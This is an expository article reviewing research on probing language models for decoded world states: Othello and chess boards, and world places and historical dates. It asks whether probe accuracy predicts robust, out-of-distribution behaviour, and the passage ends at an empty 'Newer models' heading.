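# Whether world states decoded from language models predict robust behaviour

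## What it means to decode a world state and to predict behaviour from it

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Since the early 2020s, researchers have found that they can recover facts about an outside situation from the numbers inside such networks. They can read the positions of discs or pieces from small models trained only on records of Othello or chess games, and where cities are and when people lived from general models. A network that contains something like a board or a map might keep producing sensible moves or routes in cases nobody has tested. But it might also contain the board and choose its moves without using it, and then finding the board would be a poor basis for predicting what the model does next.

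### Next-token prediction

All these models learn to predict the next token in a sequence. Tokens are words or fragments of words in ordinary text, and single moves in the Othello models. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1 \dots x_t)$, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that really came next. The models are given no rules or maps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which an Othello player can place a disc. They trained the same eight-layer design, Othello-GPT, once on 20 million games of random legal moves and once on a far smaller set of championship games.

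Othello-GPT is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers, 512 of them in Othello-GPT) at each token position and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes one step of it as

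$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward term works only on the current position. At move 20 of a game, the residual stream can therefore contain information only from moves 1 to 20. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into one score per token, and the scores into probabilities.

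### Why a list of moves is not a board

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, with columns A to H from left to right and rows 1 to 8 from top to bottom. It starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on E4 and D5, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The discs in between then flip to the player's colour. A player who has no such move forfeits the turn.

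In the sample game in World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black opens at C4. The white disc on D4 now lies between black discs on C4 and E4, so it turns black. White replies at C3, which traps D4 on the diagonal between C3 and E5, and D4 turns white again. The middle of the board then looks like this, with Black to move:

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | – | – | – | – | – |
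| **3** | – | white | – | – | – |
| **4** | – | black | white | black | – |
| **5** | – | – | black | white | – |
| **6** | – | – | – | – | – |

Black may play D3, because the white disc on D4 would lie between D3 and the black disc on D5. If White had replied at E3 instead, that move would have flipped E4 and left D4 black, so D3 would be empty but illegal. The model's entire input is "C4, C3" in the first case and "C4, E3" in the second. The legality of D3 depends on the colour of D4, but D4 cannot appear in any record of moves because the four centre squares are full from the start.

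A square is occupied if someone has played there, so it is easy to work out from the moves which squares are occupied. A disc's colour is harder to work out because any later move may have flipped it. Li and colleagues point out that this makes the full board a nonlinear function of the moves. The board and the player to move determine the set of legal moves, regardless of the earlier moves that led to that position.

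Chess games are written as strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6". A capital letter names the piece (pawns have none), and the lowercase letter and digit give the square it lands on. The string does not directly give the board position. For example, "Nf3" does not show where the knight came from or whether the move exposes the player's own king.

### Probes and their scores

To find out whether a network represents the board, researchers train a much smaller model called a probe. They run many games through the trained network, save the residual stream at some layer after each move, and pair each saved vector with the true board, which a short program can compute from the moves. The probe then learns to predict the board from the vector, while the network stays unchanged.

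A linear probe may use only weighted sums of the vector's entries. For an Othello square it computes three such sums, one per label, and picks the label with the highest. For a city it computes two, latitude and longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted their probes by ridge regression, which picks the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

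Here each row of $A$ is a saved vector, $Y$ holds the true coordinates or dates, and the term with $\lambda$ penalises large weights. The probe is restricted to weighted sums because a sufficiently flexible probe could compute the board from traces of the moves in the vector, and its success would then show little about the network. However, a linear probe can miss a state that the network encodes nonlinearly.

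Researchers score a probe on examples they kept out of its training. For categories the usual score is accuracy, the share of labels it gets right, and this needs a comparison to mean anything: a probe that answered "empty" for every Othello square would already be right about 53% of the time in the data of Li and colleagues. For coordinates and dates the score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared errors}}{\text{sum of squared distances from the average}}$$

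A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores about 0. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a raw score has no fixed meaning, because much of the answer may already be predictable from the input, before the network has computed anything.

Researchers usually split their examples at random, so the held-out games come from the same pool as the training games. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, notes that random splits test a probe only on new items from familiar groups. For example, a probe trained on Lyon and Marseille might be tested on Toulouse, another French city. A high held-out score is therefore evidence about ordinary inputs, and researchers need a separate test to learn whether the probe, or the network it reads, also works on unusual ones.

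### Readable, used, correct

When a probe succeeds on held-out items, researchers usually conclude that the network "represents" the property. Barenholtz describes how this reading grew out of a more modest one, in which a probe only showed what information a layer makes available. The modest reading is still safer, because a network may not use all the information available in its activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a simple example, in which the first half of a network turns the input into internal activations and the second half turns those activations into an output. If one part of the activations holds a perfect copy of the board, but the second half computes only from a separate part, a probe on the activations would score 100%, yet erasing the copy of the board would not change any move.

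Their formal condition for use is that some aspect of the output should be a function of what the probe reads. If $g$ reads the state from the activations, $f_2$ is the second half of the network, and $h$ picks out the aspect of the output that matters (say, which moves it favours), then there must be a function $\varphi_2$ with

$$h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$$

Experimenters check this by changing the model's activations. One method is to use a probe to find the direction in the activations that carries a feature, remove that direction, and measure how much worse the model performs. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits this method to Elazar and colleagues. Another method, an intervention in the narrower sense, is to edit the activations so that the probe's output indicates a different state, then see whether the model's output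 changes to match.

A world state is the situation at one moment, as in the table above. A world model also includes the rules by which states change, so it could be used to work out from the same table that a black disc on D3 turns D4 black. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that depends on an agent's actions. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) break the rules of Othello into three conditions (the square is empty, the move flanks something, it is the player's turn) and argue that decoding boards shows little about whether a model has captured these conditions.

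Researchers use the term "world model" more loosely than this. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately allow a state representation to count as a world model even if it cannot simulate actions. Gurnee and Tegmark, who decoded places and dates, describe their findings as basic ingredients and say they are not a dynamic causal world model. The stricter sense is more useful for questions about behaviour, because a player who represents the board accurately but has the wrong flipping rule will still make illegal moves.

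Even when a model uses a state, its output may not be correct on every input. An input is out of distribution if its kind is absent from the training data or very rare in it, so an input can be new to the model without being out of distribution. For example, almost any long Othello game is new to a model, because there are far too many possible games to memorise. A new random game is still in distribution for a model trained on random games, but it would be out of distribution for one trained on champions' games.

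Behaviour is robust if it stays correct on out-of-distribution inputs, over long sequences, and when someone deliberately searches for failures. Even a low error rate adds up over a long sequence. A model with a 1% chance of error on each move, independent of the other moves, finishes a 60-move game without an error only about 55% of the time.

### What "predicts" could mean

The claim that decoded states predict robust behaviour has at least three readings, and each calls for a different experiment.

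It could be a claim that models with better probe scores behave more robustly. Suppose a laboratory trains ten Othello transformers on different amounts of data, and a linear probe recovers the board from them with accuracies between 88% and 99%. The laboratory then has each model continue from openings that were left out of all the training games. If the models with higher probe scores make fewer illegal moves there, the scores predict robustness in this sense. The correlation would not show that the board representation causes the better play, since more data could improve probe accuracy and move legality independently. If all ten models scored 99%, the scores would vary too little to reveal much of a correlation.

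The claim could instead be that one model behaves wrongly on the inputs where the probe reads a wrong state. For example, the probe might get an important square wrong in 100 of 1,000 unfamiliar positions. If the model makes an illegal move in 40 of those 100 positions and in only 9 of the other 900, probe errors help predict illegal moves. If the counts are 5 and 45, the model makes illegal moves 5% of the time in both groups, so probe errors don't help predict them. A careful test would compare positions equally far into the game, because the probe and the model may both fail on late, crowded boards for unrelated reasons.

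In 2023 the philosopher Harding proposed a related requirement, that a representation should explain success and a misrepresentation should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the second half because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. But someone who wants a warning of failures still needs the link between misrepresented states and bad moves, whether or not it belongs in the definition.

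The remaining reading concerns intervention, where changing the state should change the output correctly. In the position in the table, Black's legal moves are C2, D3, E6 and F5. Suppose we edit the activations so that the probe decodes a black disc on D4 and every other square as before. On the edited board, D3 is illegal because it flanks nothing, while B2 and F6 have become legal. A model that computes its moves from the board should therefore drop D3 and add B2 and F6. If the edit only lowers the probability of D3, it has damaged something without showing that the model applies the rules to the board. No legal game leads to the edited board, which makes the test harder. Li and colleagues built half of their test cases from such unreachable positions.

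Success in one sense does not guarantee success in the others. A model could respond perfectly to edits to its board representation and still, after a very unusual opening, represent the wrong board and choose moves that fit it. A probe could detect that error, but not one where the model represents the board correctly and then chooses a wrong move.

### Two expectations

Li and colleagues ask whether language models rely on "surface statistics", a long list of correlations, or on a model of the process that produced the data. Correlations can fail as soon as the data change. A network that works out the state of the board and derives the legal moves from it doesn't need to have seen a particular game before, because the same procedure applies to any sequence of moves. On this view, the internal state explains why the model succeeds, and the explanation should extend to new cases, hence the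 hope that decoded world states predict robust behaviour. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) says that understanding whether and how networks learn world models is crucial for building robust AI, but concedes that the term "world model" has no precise definition.

Sceptics expect that a state can be decoded from a network even when the network's output does not depend on it. Training rewards good predictions on the training data, however the network arrives at them. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) observe that many squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, so a perfect next-move predictor could leave them out. Good performance does not show that a network models the game either, since a lookup table could predict every board in tic-tac-toe and few people would say that it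 models the game. Cao and colleagues argue that legal-move prediction and board decoding can both be near-perfect in a network that is probably memorising the statistics of its training sequences.

These expectations conflict less than they seem to. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow for networks that combine a world model with various rules of thumb, and they suspect that many networks do. Such a network might compute its moves from its model of the board in most positions and use a shortcut in the rest. The hopeful expectation would then hold only in the positions where the network uses that model, and a probe score from ordinary games does not show which positions those are.

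## Decoding the board from models trained on Othello and chess moves

The first high probe scores came from networks trained on Othello games. Li and colleagues trained one network on 80% of about 140,000 championship games from two online archives, and another on a training set of random games almost 180 times as large. They then tested each network on unseen games of the kind it had trained on, checking whether its top prediction for each move was legal. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on random games, 5.17% for the championship network, and 93.29% for an untrained network with random weights.

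At these rates, the championship network would make about three illegal choices per game, and the other network would make one in roughly every 170 games. The training sets differ in both size and style of play, so these figures alone don't show which difference matters more.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

Li and colleagues probed all three networks for the label of every square: black, white or empty. Some of their probes were linear. The others had a hidden layer between the activations and the labels:

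$$p(\text{label}) = \text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2\,x))$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream vector, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. The hidden layer lets the probe use rules that a weighted sum cannot express, such as "black if exactly one of these two features is present". The table gives the lowest error for each kind of probe across all layers.

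| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The best nonlinear probe got about one square wrong per board on the network trained on random games and six on the championship network. Probes on the untrained network did better than always guessing "empty", because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. But adding a hidden layer to the probe barely helped on that network, which suggests that the nonlinear probe was not computing the flips itself.

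Li and colleagues sorted squares by how long each had been in its current state, and found that probes of moderate size decoded squares less accurately if they had just changed or had not changed for a long time. They took this to mean that the network updates a square with some delay, and that its representation of the square later becomes less accurate.

Linear probes never got below 20% error, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly, in a form that weighted sums of its activations cannot recover. Nanda reports in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted the network did have a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was nonlinear.

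### Mine and theirs

Nanda found the answer by looking at single neurons in the network trained on random games. Some fired on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 when Black was to move, and to the opposite colours when White was to move. In both cases the opponent held D1 and the player to move held E2.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested this idea systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They relabelled every square as mine, theirs or empty from the point of view of the player to move. To see the effect of this relabelling, suppose Black plays F5 in the position after C4 and C3 from the previous section. The move traps the white disc on E5 and flips it.

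| Square | Colour before F5 | Label (Black to move) | Colour after F5 | Label (White to move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | black | mine | black | theirs |
| D4 | white | theirs | white | mine |
| E5 | white | theirs | black | theirs |
| F5 | empty | empty | black | theirs |

C4 and D4 keep their colours, but their labels change because the turn has passed to White. E5 changes colour but keeps its label. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other, so both describe the same board.

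A linear probe cannot make that translation, however. Suppose the network represents whether a disc is mine ($r = 1$) or theirs ($r = -1$), and whether Black ($t = 1$) or White ($t = -1$) is to move. A disc is black when $r$ and $t$ are equal. A linear probe for colour needs weights that make the score $at + br + c$ positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require

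$$a + b + c > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a - b + c > 0$$

and adding them gives $c > 0$. The two white cases require

$$a - b + c < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a + b + c < 0$$

and adding them gives $c < 0$. No choice of weights satisfies all four. A probe with a hidden layer can combine $r$ and $t$ correctly, and Nanda suspected that Li's nonlinear probes had learned to do this.

With the relative labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy on 1,000 held-out games. On the same network, linear probes for black, white and empty reached at most 75.0%, and nonlinear probes reached 98.7%. Garg remeasured the released network in 2026 and found that linear probes scored 98.6% with relative labels and 74.5% with colours. A decoder can beat the lower figure without working out any flips. So a linear probe can miss a state just because the researcher's labels don't match how the network encodes it.

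Later probes decoded more than the board state from this network. Nanda and colleagues decoded which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score of 97 out of 100 (F1 penalises both missed flips and false alarms). Cao and colleagues trained linear probes to separate legal moves from illegal ones, and to identify which of their three conditions for legality an illegal move broke. The directions for "legal" and "illegal" were nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.83, where −1 is exactly opposite. This is a step from decoding states towards decoding rules, but it does not establish that the network uses these directions to choose moves.

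Nanda and colleagues found that their board probes become less accurate towards the end of the game. From about move 30, they also found positions where the network's correct set of legal moves could be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggested that the network may use simpler circuits there, because most empty squares on a crowded board are legal. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error that Li and colleagues reported, because Li's figure counts only the top prediction, averaged over whole games. Sampling moves from the network's probabilities would produce far more illegal ones. Both declines happen late in the game, but we can't tell from these averages whether the board probe and the move predictions fail in the same positions.

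### Structure shared between squares

A linear probe for the whole board has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. It treats "C4 is mine" and "C5 is mine" as unrelated facts. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the network has a more economical scheme. Their probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each label. It also learns a linear map that turns the activations into a matrix $B$ for the current position. The score for label $c$ on square $s$ is then

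$$r_s^\top B\, f_c$$

so all squares share the same three label vectors, and all labels share the same 64 square vectors. With 52 numbers per square vector and two per label vector, this probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters. The ordinary linear probe has 98,304.

Any linear probe could make part of this saving. Only the differences between the three label scores matter, so two directions per square are enough, or 128 for the board. The new probe reads 104, a modest further reduction. The learned square vectors form a curved surface that follows the rows and columns of the board. The main direction in the label vectors separates empty from occupied squares, and the second separates squares labelled mine from those labelled theirs. Lee and colleagues also recovered the ordinary linear probes from the weights of their own probe, and they argue that such linear directions may be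 projections of a richer structure.

A network that handles all squares through one scheme might perform better on arrangements that were rare in its training data than a network with 64 unrelated detectors, but this is still a conjecture.

### Chess

In chess, researchers first tested whether models track the board by examining their moves, and later probed their activations. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a 12-layer transformer with the architecture of GPT-2 small on 200,000 games. They wrote each move as a starting square followed by a destination, such as "e2e4". This notation lets researchers give the model a game followed by a starting square and check whether it completes a legal move for the piece on that square.

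After "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6", for example, White has a bishop on f1. If the next token is "f1", the model should continue with e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. Predicting g1 would move the bishop sideways, and predicting g2 would put it on White's own pawn.

Toshniwal and colleagues built 1,000 such prompts from game openings of 51 to 100 moves, none of which matched the opening of any training game in full. When the prompt specified the piece that the human player moved next, the model chose a legal destination 97.7% of the time. When it specified another piece that could legally move, the figure was 91.9%. The board is equally familiar in both cases, but the second prompt often required a move that a good player would have no reason to make. This small departure from normal play more than tripled the error rate. The amount of training data had a larger effect. With 15,000 training games,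 the two figures fell to 74.0% and 65.5%.

A variant of the model can be used to compare tracking with legal play. Toshniwal and colleagues added the moving piece's letter to 15% of the moves during training, so that they could later prompt the model with "N" to get a knight's square. For pieces other than the one the player moved next, this model gave a correct square 99.6% of the time. When prompted with the square of such a piece, it gave a legal destination only 93.1% of the time. Whether a destination is legal depends on blocking pieces and the king's safety, so some of these errors may come from misplacing other pieces, and others from misapplying the rules.

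These tests measure only a model's outputs. Karvonen (2024) examined internal representations in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. He also wanted to know whether a network needs random games to form a good board representation, because Nanda and colleagues had poor results with the championship Othello network. Karvonen suspected that its training set was too small. He trained two Chess-GPT networks on 16 million human games from Lichess, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 50 million. They read and wrote games one character at a time, and 99.6% and 99.8% of their moves, respectively, were legal.

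Karvonen's linear probes classified each square into one of 13 classes: empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. He labelled the pieces "mine" or "theirs" and trained separate probes for White's and Black's moves.

| Network | Squares correct | Skill class correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0% | 70.2% |
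| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7% | 69.3% |

An accuracy of 99.6% per square means about one wrong square in every four boards, and 99.1% means more than one in every two boards. A single wrong square can matter a great deal in chess, for instance by hiding a check. Decoding was most accurate after layer 6 in the smaller network and after layer 12 in the larger one. Karvonen had expected the deeper network to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

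The skill scores come from a different kind of probe, which classifies players as having an Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) below 1550 or above 2050. Karvonen had first tried to predict the rating itself. The average error was 150 points, but a probe on an untrained network had an error of only 215, because most players in the data have similar ratings. The classification task showed a clearer gap between the trained and untrained networks, of about 20 percentage points. Estimating skill helps a network predict human moves, since weaker players choose different moves in the same position. A correctly decoded board may therefore not be enough to predict such a network's move.

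Karvonen's results show that a network can develop an accurate board representation from human games. They don't prove that the size of the training set was the problem in Othello, because a chessboard is easier to track. As Nanda points out, chess pieces never change colour.

### More models and more rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) give better evidence on the effect of training set size in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to seven-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with and without earlier training on text. When trained on the full set of random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When trained on the full championship set, the models made them between 3.3% and 13.7% of the time.

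They also trained the models on equal numbers of games, which reversed the order. With 20,000 championship games, the seven models not previously trained on text made between 4.8% and 17.7% illegal moves on other championship games. With 20,000 random games, they made between 23.7% and 37.8% on other random games. Models apparently learn to continue expert games more easily, as long as the test games are also between experts. The higher error of Li's championship network is therefore probably due to its smaller training set. This is also a reason not to treat the legal-move rate on familiar games as a measure of how well a model has learned the rules.

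Yuan and Søgaard then asked the models for two moves at a time. Error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% even with the full set of random games, and to between 21.9% and 37.2% with championship games. They take this as a sign that the models struggle to look ahead. But if the first move is legal, the second is just another next-move prediction, and two predictions with error rates below 0.1% each should include an error less than 0.2% of the time. The increase is too large to be explained by adding the two error rates, so it may partly reflect how the models generated the pair.

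Yuan and Søgaard tested whether a linear map could align one model's activations with another's, rather than fitting probes to the true board. After alignment, the cosine similarity between models ranged from 69% to 97%, which they regard as stronger evidence for an Othello world model than earlier probes had given. However, the models they aligned had trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games such models chose an illegal move at least a quarter of the time. Models can evidently have similar internal representations and still break the rules often, and two models can resemble each other because they make the same mistakes.

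Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, kept Li's eight-layer design and varied the rules. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two discs of a trapped line. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board, and a player may move to any square next to a disc of their own. A third keeps the normal rules but scrambles which token stands for which square. Chawla and colleagues trained networks on single games and on equal mixtures of two, and scored them by

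$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}{D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, U)}$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, $P$ is the true distribution of next moves, $Q$ is the network's prediction and $U$ spreads probability evenly over all moves. A perfect network scores 1, and one that guesses evenly scores 0. All their networks scored above 0.98. Linear probes could read the board in each game, though somewhat less accurately in the mixed networks.

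In a mixed network, the probe directions for normal Othello and for the variant with fewer flips were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. The similarity to normal Othello was about 0.67 for the variant with disappearing discs and only 0.03 for scrambled tokens. But when Chawla and colleagues fitted a single rotation to align the two sets of directions in each layer, the similarity for scrambled tokens rose to 0.98, compared with a baseline of 0.68 for random directions after rotation. The network seems to have learned one board structure and used it for both vocabularies.

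With mixed training, a sequence of moves also may not determine a single board. If a move traps three discs in a row, the middle one flips in normal Othello but not in the variant with fewer flips. The same moves then lead to two different boards, possibly with different legal moves, and the network's predictions must allow for both until a later move rules out one of the games.

### Where the test games came from

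Nearly all these scores come from games of the same kind as the training games. Li and colleagues randomly split individual positions rather than whole games, so positions from one game could end up in both the probe's training and test data. Nanda and colleagues used 1,000 new random games for a network trained on random games. Karvonen tested on 10,000 human games that were in neither the network's nor the probe's training data, which rules out memorised games but keeps the same style of play. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) trained its chess probes on games from the model's own training set. *MetaOthello* uses unusual variants of the Othello rules, but each network had trained on millions of games played under the rules it was tested on.

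These studies show that a simple probe can recover nearly the whole board in ordinary games, given enough training data, but they provide much less evidence about unusual games. Li and colleagues tried an opening they had removed from training, and Karvonen had his networks play from random openings, but both mainly measured the moves the networks chose. Measuring board-probe accuracy on the same games would have shown whether the decoded board was still correct and whether errors in it coincided with bad moves.

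## Decoding places and dates from general language models

Unlike Othello and chess networks, which train only on moves, general language models train on text about almost everything. That text often mentions places and dates but seldom states a city's coordinates. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract a literal map of the world and a timeline of history from such models.

### Six datasets and their scores

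They assembled three lists of places and three of dated items. The world list contains cities, lakes, buildings and other places from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and omits any place whose article had fewer than 5,000 views over three years. The US list adds counties, colleges and zip codes, and the New York City list contains places such as schools, churches, bridges and public housing. The dated items are historical figures with their year of death (1000 BC to AD 2000), songs, films and books with their release dates (1950 to 2020), and *New York Times* headlines with their publication dates (2010 to 2020).

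Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through a language model and saved the residual stream at the name's last token, the first point at which the model has processed the whole name. They did this at every layer of three Llama-2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and six smaller Pythia models.

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes were the ridge regressions described earlier, with 4,096 weights per coordinate for Llama-2-7B. A probe with that many weights could easily fit the quirks of individual names, which ridge regression discourages by penalizing large weights. They set the strength of the penalty by leaving out one training name at a time and checking how well the probe predicted it.

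These are the $R^2$ scores on held-out names, 60% of the way through the layers:

| Dataset | Names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Entertainment | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, and Llama-2 did much better than Pythia, probably because it trained on almost seven times as much text. Probes with a hidden layer did little better than linear probes, and slightly worse on the New York City data. In the early Othello work, by contrast, linear probes failed because the labels didn't match the network's encoding.

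Decoding is weakest for places in New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected this because most of the places are obscure, and they took the larger model's better score as a sign that big enough models could form detailed maps of single cities. Garg reproduced the 7B model's score almost exactly (0.218) but found that predicting location from the spelling of the names alone scores 0.33.

Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference to the scores, so the model apparently retrieves a location whenever a place name appears. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by an amount that surprised the researchers. Writing the name in capitals had a somewhat smaller effect.

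### Does the probe supply the geography?

Gurnee and Tegmark raised a serious objection to their own result. Suppose the model has no map, only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. With three countries, a probe could learn

$$\text{latitude} = 47 \cdot \text{France} + 36 \cdot \text{Japan} - 11 \cdot \text{Brazil}$$

$$\text{longitude} = 2 \cdot \text{France} + 138 \cdot \text{Japan} - 53 \cdot \text{Brazil}$$

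where each country's feature is 1 for places in that country and 0 otherwise. Lyon, Marseille and Toulouse would all land on the same point in the middle of France. That is wrong by a few hundred kilometres, which hardly matters on a map of the world, so the probe would score very well. But the numbers 47 and 2 come from the coordinates used to train the probe. The model would encode that Lyon is in France without representing where France is.

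Barenholtz gave every place the average coordinates of its true country and got an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama-2 probe. The world scores in the table therefore can't show whether a model encodes a map or only country labels.

To test whether the model had only country features, Gurnee and Tegmark removed one whole country at a time from the probe's training data, then tested the probe on that country. If it did, a probe trained without French places could not learn the weight for the France feature, and should do little better than chance on those places. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years.

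They scored this test by proximity error. Lyon's proximity error, for example, is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Lyon than Lyon's own predicted position is. A perfect prediction scores 0 and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

| Block removed | 7B, ordinary split | 7B, block removed | 70B, ordinary split | 70B, block removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
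| US state | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York borough | 0.331 | 0.473 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Century (historical figures) | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Decade (entertainment) | 0.147 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Year (headlines) | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Removing a country more than doubled the error but left it far below 0.5, while removing a borough brought the probes close to chance. Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions for removed countries and found them in roughly the right direction but not in the right place. They concluded that the model has learned relative positions, while the probe memorises how to convert these into latitude and longitude.

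Gurnee and Tegmark rightly call this weak evidence, because the model could also have features for broader categories. A feature for "in Europe" or "French-speaking" would move the probe's predictions for French places towards Belgium and Switzerland even if the probe had no French training examples. They acknowledge that a hierarchy of such features could explain their results.

### Larger gaps and finer distinctions

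Removing a country or century from a probe's training data usually leaves its neighbours in. Barenholtz tested larger gaps by removing each continent in turn. Probes on Llama-2-7B then did worse than a constant guess at the average position, with $R^2$ at −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. For the Americas, the median longitude error was 152 degrees, about the difference between New York and Delhi.

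Dates followed a similar pattern, as the probe could interpolate between periods but could not extrapolate beyond them. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and held out one period at a time. The median error was between 97 and 133 years for the three middle periods, close to the error with a random split. It rose to 337 years for the latest period and 509 for the earliest, although the earliest period is also by far the longest.

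The fault may lie with the probe rather than the model. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a theory of why coordinates are linearly readable at all. They assume that how often two place names occur together depends, apart from how common each name is, only on the distance between the places:

$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,C(\text{distance from } i \text{ to } j)$$

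Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding names $i$ and $j$ near each other in text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities of each name. For evenly spaced items, Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors learned from these statistics encode position as a set of waves, the strongest of which vary slowly across the map. A linear probe recovers a coordinate by adding waves to approximate a straight line. The proofs cover only simple word-embedding models, but they found similar slow patterns for US states inside a large language model.

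A sum of waves that looks straight over Africa, Europe and Asia may curve over the Americas. So the probe could fail on a new continent even if the model had a good but curved map of the whole world. Under either explanation, a probe is a poor tool for reading positions in regions where it had no labelled examples.

Barenholtz also tested whether the probes could order places within a country, which country labels alone cannot do. With each country's average subtracted from both the predictions and the true positions, the correlation for Llama-2-7B was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. These weak correlations underestimate what the activations contain. When Barenholtz removed everything that a linear map could predict from the country label and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Presumably the ordinary probe's weights mainly fit the large differences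 between countries rather than the small ones within them.

For historical figures, the same procedure found almost nothing beyond the century of death. Within a century, predictions correlated with the truth at 0.13 at most. A probe with an $R^2$ of 0.78 on this timeline of nearly 2,800 years still had a median error of 95 years.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, did not fix the probe's target in advance. For a place at location $z_i$ with activation vector $x_i$, Modell's probe fits a smooth function $f$ of location together with the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that predict it, minimising

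$$\sum_i \left(f(z_i) - w^\top x_i - b\right)^2$$

plus penalties for complexity. On US places in Llama-2-7B, the best function was easier to read from the activations than latitude or longitude. After a rotation that favours functions concentrated in a small area, many of them picked out single states. The corresponding functions for release dates picked out decades. These look like the membership features that Gurnee and Tegmark worried about, though the rotation encourages such a result. They also fit Gurnee and Tegmark's own guess about the model's coordinate system: a mesh of reference points at several scales, with each place encoded as a combination of the nearest ones.

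### Newer models

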